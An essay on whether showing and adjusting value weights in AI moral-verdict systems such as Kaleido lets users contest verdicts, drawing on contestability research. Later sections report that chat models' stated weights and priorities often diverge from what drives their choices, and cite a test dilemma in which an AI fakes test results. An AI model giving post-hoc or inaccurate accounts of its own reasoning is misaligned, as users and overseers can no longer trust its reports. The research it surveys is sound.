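# Whether showing and adjusting value weights lets users contest an AI's moral verdict

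## How a weighted moral verdict is produced and shown

To reach a moral verdict on an action such as breaking a promise, some AI systems list the values, rights, duties and other reasons for or against it, score each one and add up the scores. Designers can also show users how much each consideration counts, or let them change it. It is an open question whether this lets people challenge the verdict, or only makes them feel in control and makes the verdict look exact.

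A model that learns from many people's moral judgments tends to average them, which hides the disagreement. *Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) aims to keep that disagreement visible. It starts from value pluralism, the position that there are several real values that do not reduce to a single one. Its usual example is a lie that protects a friend's feelings, where honesty conflicts with friendship. The paper's system, Kaleido, shows both values with a number for each.

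### From a situation to a list

Kaleido learned from text written by GPT-4, a large language model from OpenAI. The researchers gave GPT-4 31,000 short situations that people had typed into the public demo of Delphi, an earlier model that labels actions as bad, OK or good. For each situation, GPT-4 listed the relevant values, rights and duties, explained each one, and marked whether it supports the action, opposes it or could do either. This produced 218,000 considerations, about seven per situation.

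Human annotators then checked a tenth of the data, judging whether each item was reasonable to raise. All three annotators rated an item as good 91 percent of the time, and all three accepted its support-or-oppose label 87 percent of the time. The researchers also asked about 600 people from varied backgrounds whether they personally agreed with the items. Agreement averaged 81 percent, and 30 percent of the time people reported that a perspective was missing, though many did not name it.

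With this data the researchers trained an open model, 3 billion parameters in its default size, to generate considerations and to judge them. A new situation goes through four steps:

1. Kaleido generates 100 candidate considerations, keeping the phrasings that the model rates as most probable.
2. It gives each candidate a relevance score, which is the probability the model puts on "relevant" as against "irrelevant". Candidates below a threshold drop out, with separate thresholds for values, rights and duties.
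3. Working down from the most relevant, it discards any candidate that comes too close in wording or meaning to one it has already kept.
4. It scores the valence of the survivors: how probable the model finds "supports", "opposes" and "either".

On average, about eight of a hundred candidate considerations pass the thresholds. The researchers tuned the thresholds so that the lists would resemble GPT-4's, and other settings gave averages of five or eleven. A user who sees eight sliders therefore had no say in which other considerations were removed.

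The duplicate check compares values only with values, rights only with rights and duties only with duties. For "driving at the maximum speed of the road", Kaleido lists both safety as a value and a right to safety as opposing the action. It also lists rule-following, law-abiding behavior and a duty to follow traffic laws as opposing it. A sum can therefore count one concern two or three times, and a user who wants to reduce its weight has to find every copy.

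The model learned to score relevance from examples in which the items GPT-4 had listed for a situation were labeled "relevant" and items from other situations were labeled "irrelevant". As Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge, the score is therefore closer to a prediction of whether GPT-4 would have mentioned an item than to a measure of whether the item matters, and it correlates only modestly with human judgments of relevance.

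### From the list to a verdict

Judging was not the main purpose. Sorensen and colleagues present the verdict as an easy extension of a system for modeling values, and the rule fits on one line:

V(a) = Σ R(v|a) × V(v|a)

Here a is the action and v is a consideration on the list. R(v|a) is the consideration's relevance to the action, V(v|a) is its valence, and the sum V(a) is the verdict. Kaleido gives valence as three probabilities that add up to one. Subtracting the probability of "opposes" from the probability of "supports" gives a single number between -1 and +1, so a negative V(a) counts against the action.

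The paper claims that anybody can inspect how each value contributes to the formula's outcome, and that "users can easily assign a weight of zero" to values they want left out. Both claims are true of the formula, since a person can check a sum of eight products by hand. But they cover only the last step, and nobody checks by hand the neural network that produces the eight pairs of numbers. Participants in the paper's human studies rate the lists, labels and explanations, while the paper presents the zero weight only as a property of the formula.

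On four collections of human moral judgments, the plain sum matched the label between 48.2 and 77.9 percent of the time. Delphi, which had been trained on labels of this kind, matched 78.0 to 86.5 percent. On two of the four collections, Kaleido barely beat always guessing the most common label. The researchers then fitted a small statistical correction to the output, which raised the worst result from 48.2 to 63.0 percent. They read this as a sign that the output contained the right information but was badly scaled, which seems fair. The correction also matters for any display of the verdict, because once it is applied, the sum alone no longer determines the label.

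Relevance and valence depend on the details of the case. The researchers show this with three versions of one event: Leticia kisses Marco, she kisses him without his consent, and she kisses him when he is sick. Consent can count for or against the kiss in the first version, but it counts against it in the second. Health hardly matters in the first two versions, but in the third it becomes relevant and counts against the kiss.

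### Adding a weight for the user

A value weight is a different sort of number. It sets how much a consideration counts in the verdict, and it comes from a person or a policy. Writing it as w(v), with a default of 1, gives:

V(a) = Σ w(v) × R(v|a) × V(v|a)

When every weight is 1, this is the original rule. Setting a weight to 0 is the opt-out that Sorensen and colleagues describe. The figures below, which are invented and not output from Kaleido, illustrate the weighted rule for the lie that protects a friend's feelings.

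| Consideration | Relevance | Valence | Contribution, all weights at 1 | Contribution, honesty at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.9 | -0.8 | -0.72 | -0.36 |
| Friend's well-being | 0.8 | +0.9 | +0.72 | +0.72 |
| Trust | 0.6 | -0.5 | -0.30 | -0.30 |
| Total | | | -0.30 | +0.06 |

At the default weights, the total is -0.30 and the verdict is against the lie. Halving the weight of honesty raises the total to +0.06, which changes the verdict to in favor. Well-being and trust together contribute +0.42, and honesty contributes -0.72 times its weight, so the total reaches zero when the honesty weight is 0.42 / 0.72, or about 0.58. The verdict switches from against the lie to in favor when the weight falls below that value.

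Raising the weight of the friend's well-being above about 1.42 also reverses the verdict. Lowering the weight of trust does not, because honesty and well-being cancel, so even a trust weight of zero produces only an exact tie. Scaling all three weights by the same factor doesn't change the verdict either, since only the ratios between them affect which side wins. For example, moving every slider to half shrinks the total to -0.15 but leaves the verdict the same.

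This example is deliberately close. Changing the weights has much less effect on the verdict in a lopsided case. Sorensen and colleagues wrote ten plainly bad actions, such as genocide and neglecting your child, and ten plainly good ones. Kaleido produced no supporting considerations for any of the bad actions and no opposing considerations for any of the good ones. If every consideration on a list has negative valence, no set of non-negative weights can produce approval.

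The researchers also found a rough way to identify close cases by measuring how evenly Kaleido's output is spread over the possible answers. The spread was larger for the 680 scenarios labeled highly ambiguous in an existing test set than for the 687 labeled clear. It was also larger for controversial social norms. A person's priorities could plausibly decide such cases, so an adjustable weight is most useful there.

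### Later systems that weigh values

*SafetyAnalyst* (Li, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), which shares six authors with the Kaleido paper, gives the fullest working example of a weighted sum. It presents a system that decides whether it would be harmful for an AI to answer a given prompt. Moderating content is quite different from judging a person's conduct, but the arithmetic is similar.

A language model lists everyone the answer might affect, the actions that might harm or benefit them, and the effects of those actions, with a likelihood, severity and immediacy for each effect. The aggregation rule multiplies the weights for these features, adds up the products for harms and subtracts those for benefits. An operator can set the 28 weights by hand to match a policy, or fit them to a community's labels of what is safe and unsafe.

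The published weights were fitted to 500 prompts, half harmful and half benign, and they seem odd as a statement of values. Defamation has the highest weight of any harmful action, ahead of child harm, and a benefit counts for 7.59 percent as much as a comparable harm. Li and colleagues interpret the weights as measuring the safety values of whoever labeled the data. That may be partly right, but a fitted weight can also reflect which categories happened to separate harmful from benign prompts in this sample. Someone who sees the chart and asks why defamation outranks child harm might therefore get an explanation of the data set rather than an ethical reason.

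Using a visible sum with 28 readable parameters did not reduce accuracy much. The system's average F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) across public benchmarks was 81.2, compared with 81.6 for GPT-4 and 71.7 for the next best dedicated moderation system. However, the authors warn that adding up harms and benefits will not ultimately be enough for safe decisions, and they leave the question of values that share no common measure to future work.

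*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) describes the closest match to the user's weight in the formula above. Its system measures a person's priorities with a 57-item questionnaire covering 19 basic values, then subtracts the person's average from each score. A language model rates each value's relevance to a request for advice as 0, 0.5 or 1. The system multiplies each value's adjusted score by its relevance, keeps the two values with the highest products, and steers the advice toward them.

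This score is the value's weight times its relevance. It leaves out valence, and the scores are not summed to produce a verdict. A value ranked third is not used as a steering target. This narrow selection seems to help, since giving the model only the selected values matched people's profiles better than giving it the whole profile.

Other methods describe the priorities in text and leave the weighing to the language model. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) gives a model a list of 60 moral values, each with an importance from 0 to 1, and has it judge a dilemma as acceptable or unacceptable by that profile. The model processes the numbers as text instead of applying them in a formula, so nobody can recalculate the verdict from them. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) drops the numbers and describes a person in phrases such as "Believes insects have a right to live". Such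 a profile is easy to read and argue with, but nobody can compute the point at which changing a priority would reverse the verdict.

### Weights and targets

Many interfaces that seem to offer weights actually offer targets. A weight sets how much a value counts, while a target sets how much of that value the answer should show. They are easy to confuse because both can appear as a slider from 0 to 1 labeled "care".

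In *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the user sets a target between 0 and 1 for attributes such as care, fairness or loyalty. A language model scores each candidate answer on the same attributes, using five worked examples as a guide. In the paper's moral data set, a score of 1 means that an answer fully agrees with a value, 0.5 is neutral, and 0 means that it goes against the value. The software then selects the answer whose scores are the shortest straight-line distance from the user's targets.

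When a user sets a value to zero, the system's choice can depend on whether it treats the setting as a target or a weight. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that the system has two candidate replies to the friend: a kind truth that scores 0.9 on honesty and 0.8 on care, and a curt lie that scores 0.1 and 0.6. The user sets care to 0.8 and honesty to zero. If the settings are targets, the truth is 0.90 away from them and the lie about 0.22, so the system picks the lie, even if the user only meant it to ignore honesty. If zero is a weight, honesty does not count, and the system picks the truth because it matches the care setting exactly.

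Targets and weights also differ at middle settings. With an honesty target of 0.5, the kind truth and the lie each miss by 0.4, the truth for being too honest and the lie for not being honest enough. With a positive weight, extra honesty never counts against an option. Users of the target method can leave an attribute out, which has the same effect as a zero weight, but they cannot make one attribute count twice as much as another. Adams and colleagues leave uneven weighting to future work.

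Their choices matched the target somewhat more often than chance, for instance 58.1 percent of the time on the moral questions with a small language model. In the same role, with attribute scores built from valence alone, Kaleido did only marginally better than picking at random. Its performance evidently varies a lot between settings. On medical triage choices in *ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025), where the target was the high or low end of an attribute, the largest Kaleido model chose correctly 82.6 percent of the time on average, the best result of any method tested. It still got only 50 percent on fairness, no better than most of the models that had no target.

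In one triage scenario, a car injures a thief and the person who tried to stop him, and the thief is hurt worse. The unaligned model treats the thief first. When the user sets the target to high "moral desert", meaning that deserving people should come first, a model working from a written instruction treats the other person first. That one menu choice reverses the decision, but it doesn't specify how much worse the thief's injuries would have to be for him to go first again, which a weight would have to do.

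Setting target strengths for values remains popular. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) takes pairs of a value and an intensity from the user or a profile, and a language model tries to write an answer that expresses each value at the stated strength. The researchers used the older system, Kaleido, to draft the plain-language values on the menu, but did not use its weighted sum.

### Three ways to show it

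An interface can also let people choose values without using numbers. *ComVas* (Padhi, Dognin and colleagues, 2024) describes a demonstration system from IBM in which the user picks from care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Five language models, each tuned toward one of these values, each write an answer, and another model combines the answers according to the user's selection. The screen shows the combined answer along with alternatives, including one for each value.

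Padhi and colleagues' worked example is a question from someone whose girlfriend has threatened suicide over a break-up. The user selects care and fairness. The care model's output includes a warning that such threats should always be taken seriously, and the fairness model's output includes a suggestion to involve a neutral third party, such as a therapist or mediator. The combined answer repeats the suggestion almost word for word and leaves out the warning. Padhi and colleagues describe the display as giving the user transparent reasoning behind the answer. The display does let the user see both models' outputs and notice that the warning is missing, but it doesn't explain why the warning was dropped when both values were selected equally.

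For a verdict that does come from a sum, designers have three displays to choose from, and the invented lie shows how they differ.

A static list of reasons, like those in Kaleido's published examples, would read: honesty opposes, the friend's well-being supports, trust opposes. Honesty and well-being cancel exactly, so trust, the least relevant of the three, decides the verdict. A reader who sees only the list can spot an absurd or missing entry, but will probably conclude, wrongly, that two reasons outnumbered one or that honesty decided the matter.

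A display with visible weights shows the numbers but doesn't let anyone change them. In Kaleido's own formula every weight is 1, so the weights alone would appear as three identical figures and wouldn't explain the verdict. Readers also need the relevance and valence scores, which let them redo the sum and see how trust affected the verdict.

With adjustable weights, users can lower the weight on honesty from 1 to 0.5 and see the score change from -0.30 to +0.06. This adds no information, since anyone with the full set of numbers could calculate that the verdict reverses at 0.58. But few people will do the algebra, and users can find the same point by dragging a slider. Dragging it also replaces the developer's weights on the screen with the user's own.

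## What it means to contest a verdict

A user who lowers the weight on honesty to 0.5 gets a verdict in favor of the lie. Nobody has to consider whether the earlier verdict was wrong, and the next person who asks about the same lie still gets that verdict. Whether this counts as a challenge depends on what contesting requires, and researchers disagree about that. In *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, Walsh, Leihn and colleagues (2025) complained that explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI outputs understandable, had no formal definition of contestability, and they proposed one. Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) pointed out that laws on explaining AI decisions give no guidelines for turning their provisions into system requirements.

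A system is contestable if people can challenge its output on stated grounds and someone must respond. A ground is a reason that can turn out to be right or wrong. "The verdict ignores that my friend is seriously ill" is a ground, while "I don't like it" gives a reviewer nothing to assess. Responding means examining the ground, then either changing the outcome or giving a reason for keeping it.

### Explaining, adjusting, overriding and appealing

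An explanation describes how an output came about. In *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024) imagine a bank whose software lends only to people in continuous employment, defined as having a job and no career breaks. A rejected applicant can learn from an explanation that her career break was the reason, but the refusal stands. She contests it when she replies that her employer encouraged the break for training and supplies evidence, and the bank has to address her reply and the evidence.

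Personal adjustment means changing the settings to change one's own output, with no one obliged to respond. Moving the honesty slider is an example. The slider works the same way whether the user has thought hard about kindness or just wants permission to lie.

To override an output is to replace or block it on one's own authority. *Contestable Camera Cars* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023) describes how Amsterdam uses camera cars to check parking. Software reads the license plates and looks up whether each driver has paid. If a driver hasn't paid, an inspector examines four photos and can stop the fine, for instance because someone was unloading the car. The driver takes no part in this review and may never hear of it.

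In an appeal, a person asks a reviewer to reconsider one decision through a set procedure. Drivers in Amsterdam, for example, have six weeks to appeal a parking fine on a website that shows them the photos. Appeals are the most familiar way to contest a decision, but they are narrow. An appeal against one fine doesn't address whether five minutes is long enough to pay. Reviewers can also check a parking fine against written rules, but no such rules exist for judging a lie told to protect a friend's feelings.

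Computer scientists also use the term recourse for a person's ability to change a model's decision by changing the inputs. A rejected borrower, for example, might receive a list of changes that would get the loan approved. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, report the criticism that such a list assumes the refusal was correct. The verdict on the lie likewise reverses at an honesty weight of about 0.58. From this figure, a user can learn what to change to get the other answer, but not whether the original answer was a mistake.

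### Human intervention and the exchange of reasons

In *Human intervention in automated decision-making* (2019), the legal scholar Marco Almada argues that, at a minimum, users and third parties should be able to effectively get a person to intervene in an automated decision. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) quotes this requirement. Almada also wants a representative sample of the people affected to take part in designing the system before deployment.

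That early stage matters a good deal for a weighted moral verdict because Kaleido's thresholds and formula are already set by the time a user sees a list. Anyone who disputes those choices would have to raise the matter with the developers, preferably before release.

Sarra (2020), in *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, thinks human intervention is not enough, because someone can intervene and leave the person affected no better off. A company could instruct a qualified executive to look at the machine's decisions and always confirm them. Even without such an instruction, reviewers who overrule a usually reliable machine have to explain why to their employer, so Sarra expects them to confirm its decisions.

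Sarra models contesting on the *contestatio* of Roman law, in which the parties fixed the terms of their dispute so that it could go to judgment. Contesting is "an articulate act of defense", which is more than voicing an opinion. It requires a hearing, a chance to bring evidence, and a decision from someone impartial. Moving a slider involves none of these, although the user could go on to contest the verdict if there were somewhere to take the objection.

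A company might build a second automated procedure to handle disputes about the first one's decisions. Sarra doubts that this would be acceptable, because a challenge concerns one person's particular situation, which statistics about other cases can't settle. Leofante and colleagues are more open to automated responses. In their scheme, the system assesses the grounds for a challenge and revises its own decision process, and even the challenger can be a machine.

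This disagreement matters for moral verdicts because the easiest way to answer a user's objection is to have the model that produced the verdict generate a reply. That reply might well be sensible. But a duty to respond has to fall on a person or an organization, and a good automated reply doesn't show that anyone has taken on that duty.

### Explaining a decision and justifying it

Sarra also argues that a full list of a neural network's connection weights would show how it reached its output but not why. Henin and Le Métayer, whose work Alfrink and colleagues summarize, make a more general distinction between explanations, which are descriptive and stay inside the system, and justifications, which are normative and appeal to a standard outside it. Contesting a decision means arguing that it is inappropriate or inadequate, so people need a justification as well as an explanation.

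Muralidharan and Savulescu argue that understanding why a decision is correct helps people contest it more than transparency about the algorithm's inner workings does. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, hold that contesting a decision requires transparency about its rationale. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, build a framework around the distinction between explaining a decision and justifying it.

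With moral verdicts, it is easy to mistake a description of the calculation for a justification. The full sum for the lie reads like a moral argument because its labels are moral words, but it only describes how the verdict was calculated. Justifying the verdict would require explaining why honesty and the friend's well-being deserve the same weight here, or why trust should count separately from honesty at all. Value weights are closer to reasons than the connection weights Sarra had in mind, since a person can at least ask whether honesty ought to count that much, but the display doesn't contain the answer.

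### Contesting more than one output

Alfrink and colleagues look beyond single decisions. They call AI contestable if it is open and responsive to human intervention throughout its lifecycle and sets up a procedural relationship between the people it affects and the people in charge of it. Their framework, drawn from a literature review, has five system features and six development practices, such as monitoring after release and oversight by third parties. Adjustable weights provide only part of what the five features call for.

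| Feature | What it involves | What adjustable weights supply |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in safeguards | Limits on what the system can do alone, such as a second system that flags disagreements for human review | Nothing |
| Interactive control | People correct or override an output, or add information | The sliders |
| Explanations | An account of the decision, including why it counts as a good one | Weights and scores, without the reasons behind them |
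| Human review and intervention requests | Affected people ask questions, record disagreement and get a review | Nothing |
| Tools for scrutiny | Documentation that lets outsiders examine the system as a whole | The default weights, if the developer publishes them |

In the framework, interactive control is mainly for the professionals who run a system, and only in some cases for the people it affects. The framework is based mostly on theoretical papers, and nobody had validated it when Alfrink and colleagues studied it in Amsterdam. They made a video of an imaginary contestable camera car and interviewed 17 civil servants about it. Answering people takes staff, unlike offering a slider, and one of the main obstacles was that cities would have to expand their capacity to develop and run AI responsibly.

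Lyons, Velloso and Miller analyzed 65 submissions on Australia's draft AI ethics framework, which made contestability a principle in its own right. Some submitters treated contestability as an end in itself and others as a means to fairness, accountability or autonomy, but they agreed that it should protect individuals. Most pictured a review after the decision, usually by a person and much like existing reviews of human decisions. Only a couple considered contesting a decision inside the AI system itself, where a slider would be. The sample leaned toward academics and companies, so it is weak evidence of what the public expects.

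In the typical procedure that these submissions describe, a person learns of a decision, gets an explanation, finds a clear route to a review and receives a new outcome. Before any of that, someone must decide what people can contest, who may contest it, who is accountable and what kind of review they get. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2020), in *Fair and Responsible AI*, also considered letting people contest a decision directly through an interface. They suspected that its novelty and the lack of human contact could make the process seem less fair.

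Leofante and colleagues sort the literature by what people contest, who contests it and by what method. Their own scheme has three possible targets, and the lie illustrates them:

- The output. A user objects that the verdict against the lie is wrong, whatever produced it.
- The reasoning in this case. Trust was the least relevant of the three considerations and should not have settled the matter.
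- The model in general. Adding up scores is the wrong way to decide between honesty and friendship.

A person can object to the output without being given an explanation, just as the loan applicant can object to being refused whatever the reason. Leofante and colleagues consider explanations essential for objecting to the reasoning or the model. They also find that a score for each input often isn't enough. An applicant who learns only that career breaks counted against her has less to argue with than one who sees the rule and can object that it is biased against people who take parental leave. A weighted verdict has an advantage here because its formula is a rule that people can read, though the formula covers only the last step in reaching the verdict.

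Work on contestability mostly concerns people on the receiving end of a decision, such as borrowers and welfare recipients, or third parties who act for them. Moral verdicts fit this model awkwardly because the user can be the one making the decision. If someone asks an AI whether to lie to a friend, the friend has more reason than the user to object to a verdict in favor of lying, but cannot adjust the value weights.

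### Grounds for contesting a moral machine

Aijaz (2024), in *Contesting Artificial Moral Agents*, offers a framework specifically for AI systems that claim to make moral decisions. It lists five grounds for contesting them:

- Ethical: the decision has bad consequences, breaks a duty or fails a standard of virtue.
- Epistemological: the system worked from facts that were false, missing or beside the point, or it learned from biased data.
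- Explainable: people cannot find out what led to the decision.
- Empirical: the system had the right information and understood the context, but its answer fails in practice.
- Evaluative: people have no way to give feedback, intervene or override.

The distinction between ethical and epistemological grounds helps in judging sliders. If a user objects to the verdict against the lie because the system gives kindness too little weight, the ground is ethical, and changing a weight is a suitable fix. If the user objects because the system had no information about the friend's serious illness, the ground is epistemological, and the fix is to correct the relevance or valence of the friend's well-being. Turning down honesty would produce the verdict the user wanted, but for the wrong reason, and if the software saved the setting, it would affect later cases in which nobody was ill.

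Aijaz accepts any valid ethical theory as a basis for an ethical objection, provided that it takes in the relevant information and doesn't pass on personal bias. By that standard, putting a lower weight on honesty is not enough to support an ethical objection, because the user would still have to explain what makes the lower weight more than a preference.

The framework also classifies a challenge by who feels the effects (an individual, those close to them, a society or the whole world) and by the phase of production at which it comes. It expresses the result as an intersection of phase, grounds and effects, whose values the challenger assigns by subjective judgment. In practice this is a checklist, and the notation makes it look more exact than it is.

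It is also a conceptual proposal. Aijaz developed it by posing questions and consulting experts, and there are no data on whether users can apply the five grounds or would succeed in contesting a verdict with them. Aijaz acknowledges that some cases have no clear ethical answer and that outside challenges usually come once a system is already in use. Aijaz also writes that a problem becomes easier to contest once it affects a community instead of one person. This puts someone who gets a bad verdict in a private conversation at a disadvantage.

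### Five conditions for adjustable weights

The argument for adjustable weights is that people who can see and change how much each consideration counted can contest the verdict without a lawyer or a degree in statistics. This is true only if five conditions hold.

1. The display is faithful, meaning that its weights are the ones that produced the verdict. Otherwise the user disputes a figure that played no part in the decision. Leofante and colleagues ask the same of explanations, because faithfulness points a dispute toward the real fault and makes redress more effective.
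2. The numbers mean something. With the lie, a user who sets honesty to 0.55 and one who sets it to 0.60 get opposite verdicts. If neither can say what the difference stands for, neither has a ground to offer, and a reviewer can't tell whether the default of 1 was a mistake.
3. Users understand the numbers and catch errors. Someone who doesn't notice that a list contains safety twice has no reason to object to the double counting. Lyons, Velloso and Miller warn that people often take technology to be more objective than humans, so it may never occur to them that an output is wrong.
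4. The controls can express the user's objection. The loan applicant wants an exception for breaks that an employer encouraged. A slider that makes every career break count less would give her the loan, but it would also change the rule in cases she never meant to dispute. Leofante and colleagues describe a remedy that fits her objection, which is to revise the rule so that it allows exceptions for training or parental leave. They propose structured arguments as a way to make such revisions.
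5. Someone must answer the objection. Without this, the user has only personal adjustment, however good the display is.

Showing and adjusting value weights can fail to let users contest a verdict in several ways. If the displayed weights don't reflect how the AI reached its verdict, users object to the wrong thing. If the numbers are meaningless, the objection has no content. Users who miss the errors won't object at all, and controls that are too narrow keep users from expressing their objection accurately. If no one has to answer, even an accurate, well-founded and clearly expressed objection can leave the default verdict unchanged for everyone else.

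A duty to answer can make up for some failures in the other conditions. A reviewer who must respond can accept a written complaint that no slider could express, or can demand the system's records and discover that the display was unfaithful. Better sliders cannot make up for a missing duty to answer, because they don't oblige anyone to respond.

Defenders of adjustable weights can reply that these conditions are too strict. Few procedures for challenging human decisions would meet them all, yet people still use those procedures to get wrong decisions reversed. Lyons, Velloso and Miller describe a case that partly supports this reply. For four years Australia used an automated system, now known as robo-debt, that compared welfare payments with tax returns and sent people notices of debt. The government pressed recipients to prove that they owed nothing, although the law required the government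 to prove that they did. Some people went to a tribunal and had their debts overturned.

So a poor procedure was worth having for those who used it. But many recipients never contested their notices, and the system kept running despite the tribunal's decisions. The government conceded that the system was unlawful and agreed to refunds only after a class action. Partial contestability can also do harm when it serves as an excuse. Lyons, Velloso and Miller cite a report that governments have pointed to existing appeals to resist oversight and reform. A company could likewise point to its sliders when someone complains about the default weights.

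Robo-debt is also very different from advice about a lie. Its victims had little information but could go to a tribunal that was obliged to decide, whereas a user with eight sliders has plenty of information but nowhere to appeal. The case is therefore good evidence that even a flawed procedure is worth having if someone must answer, and much weaker evidence for detailed controls when nobody has to. Such controls could still help a person work out an objection, for instance by showing that trust alone decided the verdict, but the person would then need somewhere to take it.

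## Whether the displayed weights are the ones that decide

Someone can contest a verdict by objecting to a weight of 1 on honesty only if that weight helped produce the verdict. The weight may be part of the formula that computes the verdict. But it may instead come from a simpler model that a developer fitted to the verdicts afterwards, or from an explanation written by a chat model. The weight can look the same on a screen in all three cases.

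### Weights inside the formula

In an additive system like Kaleido, the displayed weights produce the verdict. If a user halves the weight on honesty, the total changes by exactly the amount the display implies.

The scores that the weights multiply are harder to trace. If honesty has a valence of -0.8, the user can see that -0.8 entered the sum but not what in the story led the neural network to that figure. Kaleido can also generate a sentence about each consideration, for example that someone who values honesty may do better to tell the truth even if it hurts. Sorensen and colleagues accurately call these sentences post-hoc rationales, because the model generates them as a separate task and the formula never uses them. A reader therefore can't tell whether the sentence gives the reason for the -0.8.

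Users also can't see the filter that shortens the list. Sorensen and colleagues tuned its thresholds to match GPT-4's lists, so nobody chose the cut-off on moral grounds, but it can still decide a case. Suppose the invented list for the lie had a fourth candidate, the friend's right to make informed choices, with a relevance of 0.35 and a valence of -0.6, which would contribute -0.21. With a relevance threshold of 0.4, the candidate drops out, and the verdict reverses when the honesty weight falls below 0.58, as before. With a threshold of 0.3, it stays, and the user has to lower the honesty weight below about 0.29 to reverse the verdict. At an honesty weight of 0.5, the verdict is therefore for the lie with the higher threshold and against it with the lower one, and the user would see nothing on the screen that explains the difference.

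A developer could easily fix this part by showing the discarded candidates with their scores and the threshold. Showing how the network works inside is much harder. Even so, with an additive display, a user who thinks that -0.8 is too harsh is disputing a number that did affect the verdict.

### Weights fitted afterwards

Many systems have no such formula. A developer can still produce weights by collecting the system's verdicts on many cases and fitting a linear model, known as a surrogate, that predicts them from a few features. Its coefficients look like value weights, but they summarize verdicts that something else produced. (SafetyAnalyst's weights also came from fitting, but that system then uses them to decide, so they belong with the formulas above.)

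The coefficients can mislead badly if the original system doesn't work by adding things up. Vowels (2021), in *Misspecification and Unreliable Interpretations in Psychology and Social Science*, calls this problem functional misspecification, meaning that the model's form is too rigid for the relationship it describes. In simulations, two variables with a U-shaped or wave-shaped relationship had a correlation of about zero, although they clearly depended on each other. Vowels writes for psychologists who model human data, but the same mathematics applies to a model of an AI's verdicts.

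Suppose a model judges a lie to a friend by whether the truth would hurt them. Hurt counts in favor of the lie if the friend hasn't asked for an honest opinion and against it if they have, perhaps because people who ask about something painful especially need a true answer. The last column shows the best-fitting linear model when all four cases are equally common.

| Truth would hurt | Friend asked for honesty | Model's score for the lie | Surrogate's score |
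|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | +0.5 |
| Yes | No | +1 | +0.5 |
| No | Yes | 0 | -0.5 |
| Yes | Yes | -1 | -0.5 |

Hurt is the only thing that moves this model away from neutral, but the surrogate gives it a weight of 0 and gives the friend's request a weight of -1. A user who saw those weights would wrongly conclude that the model ignores the friend's feelings, and might well complain about it.

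The weights also depend on which cases the developer collected. If only one friend in ten had asked for honesty, the same method applied to the same model would give hurt a weight of 0.8. Collecting more cases of the same kind doesn't help, and Vowels warns that larger samples may only reinforce the wrong conclusion. Adding a term for the combination of hurt and request would fit all four rows exactly. But the developer would first have to suspect that the combination matters, and the user would get a slider labeled something like "hurt, when asked".

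Moving a slider on a surrogate changes the surrogate's total but not the original model. The developer could let the surrogate make the decisions from then on. The displayed weights would then determine the verdicts, but the verdicts would no longer come from the model the surrogate was supposed to explain.

### Weights that a chat model writes down

A chat model that advises on the lie may write that it gave the friend's well-being slightly more weight than honesty, but it may not have calculated any weighted sum. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) uses the term "post-hoc reasoning" for steps a model constructs to justify a predetermined answer. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) raises the same worry about moral explanations, which can be fluent without any causal connection to the output.

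*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) directly tested whether models can report the weights behind their own choices. The researchers set up 100 characters, each facing one kind of choice. Macbeth, for instance, was always shopping for a condo. The options differed on five attributes, such as ceiling height, and each attribute had a weight between -100 and +100 that helped determine which option the character preferred. The weights were random, so nobody could guess the preferences. The researchers trained two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on 50 choices per character and never showed them the weights.

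They then had each model make 50 new choices per character and used these to estimate the weights it was actually using. In separate conversations, they asked it how heavily it was weighing each attribute. The reported and estimated weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. Reports from the original versions of the two models, without the training, correlated with those weights at only 0.10 and -0.01, so common sense can't explain the result.

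After the researchers trained the models on examples of correct reports, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75 for characters outside those examples. The training also improved the models' reports of preferences that the researchers had not instilled. For new characters, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in the smaller model. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues know of for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

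A model's reported weights therefore should not all be dismissed as made up. But with a correlation of 0.54, they account for only about 29 percent of the variation in the actual weights, so any single figure could be far off. The researchers also averaged up to ten reports per character, while a user normally sees one.

Choosing a condo is also very different from judging a lie, and the design favored weights because a weighted sum had generated the training choices. Nobody knows whether a chat model's moral verdict has that form. For the models' own preferences, the researchers had to assume a weighted sum to estimate the "actual" weights, so their benchmark could be misspecified in the same way as a surrogate.

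*Evaluating LLM Understanding via Structured Tabular Decision Simulations* (2025), which also concerns non-moral decisions, is less encouraging. It compared models' own rankings of which features mattered with rankings based on their behavior. It describes Gemini 2.5 Pro's claimed ranking as aligned with its behavior, but the rank correlation was 0.25, which is weak. The models' claimed rankings also matched the features' real statistical links to the outcome more closely than the behavior-based rankings did. One would expect this pattern if the models were describing how a sensible judge would decide rather than how they had decided.

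### Stated and revealed priorities

For moral choices, researchers have mostly compared the values a model ranks highly when asked with the values its choices favor. In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this with 16 values from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI. To get the stated ranking, they asked each model 1,200 questions, such as which of two values is more important to uphold.

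The revealed ranking came from 3,000 dilemmas with two possible actions each. In one, an AI system finds that another AI has been faking test results, but exposing it would halt trials that are helping terminally ill patients. A language model had listed the values behind each action, and each choice counted as a win for the values behind the chosen action.

The models' stated rankings were weakly and negatively correlated with the rankings inferred from their choices, at -0.115 for GPT-4o and -0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Privacy came 14th in both models' stated rankings but first in their choices. A user who relied on the stated ranking would have thought that privacy hardly affected those choices. The choices were more consistent across settings than the stated rankings were across different wordings of the question.

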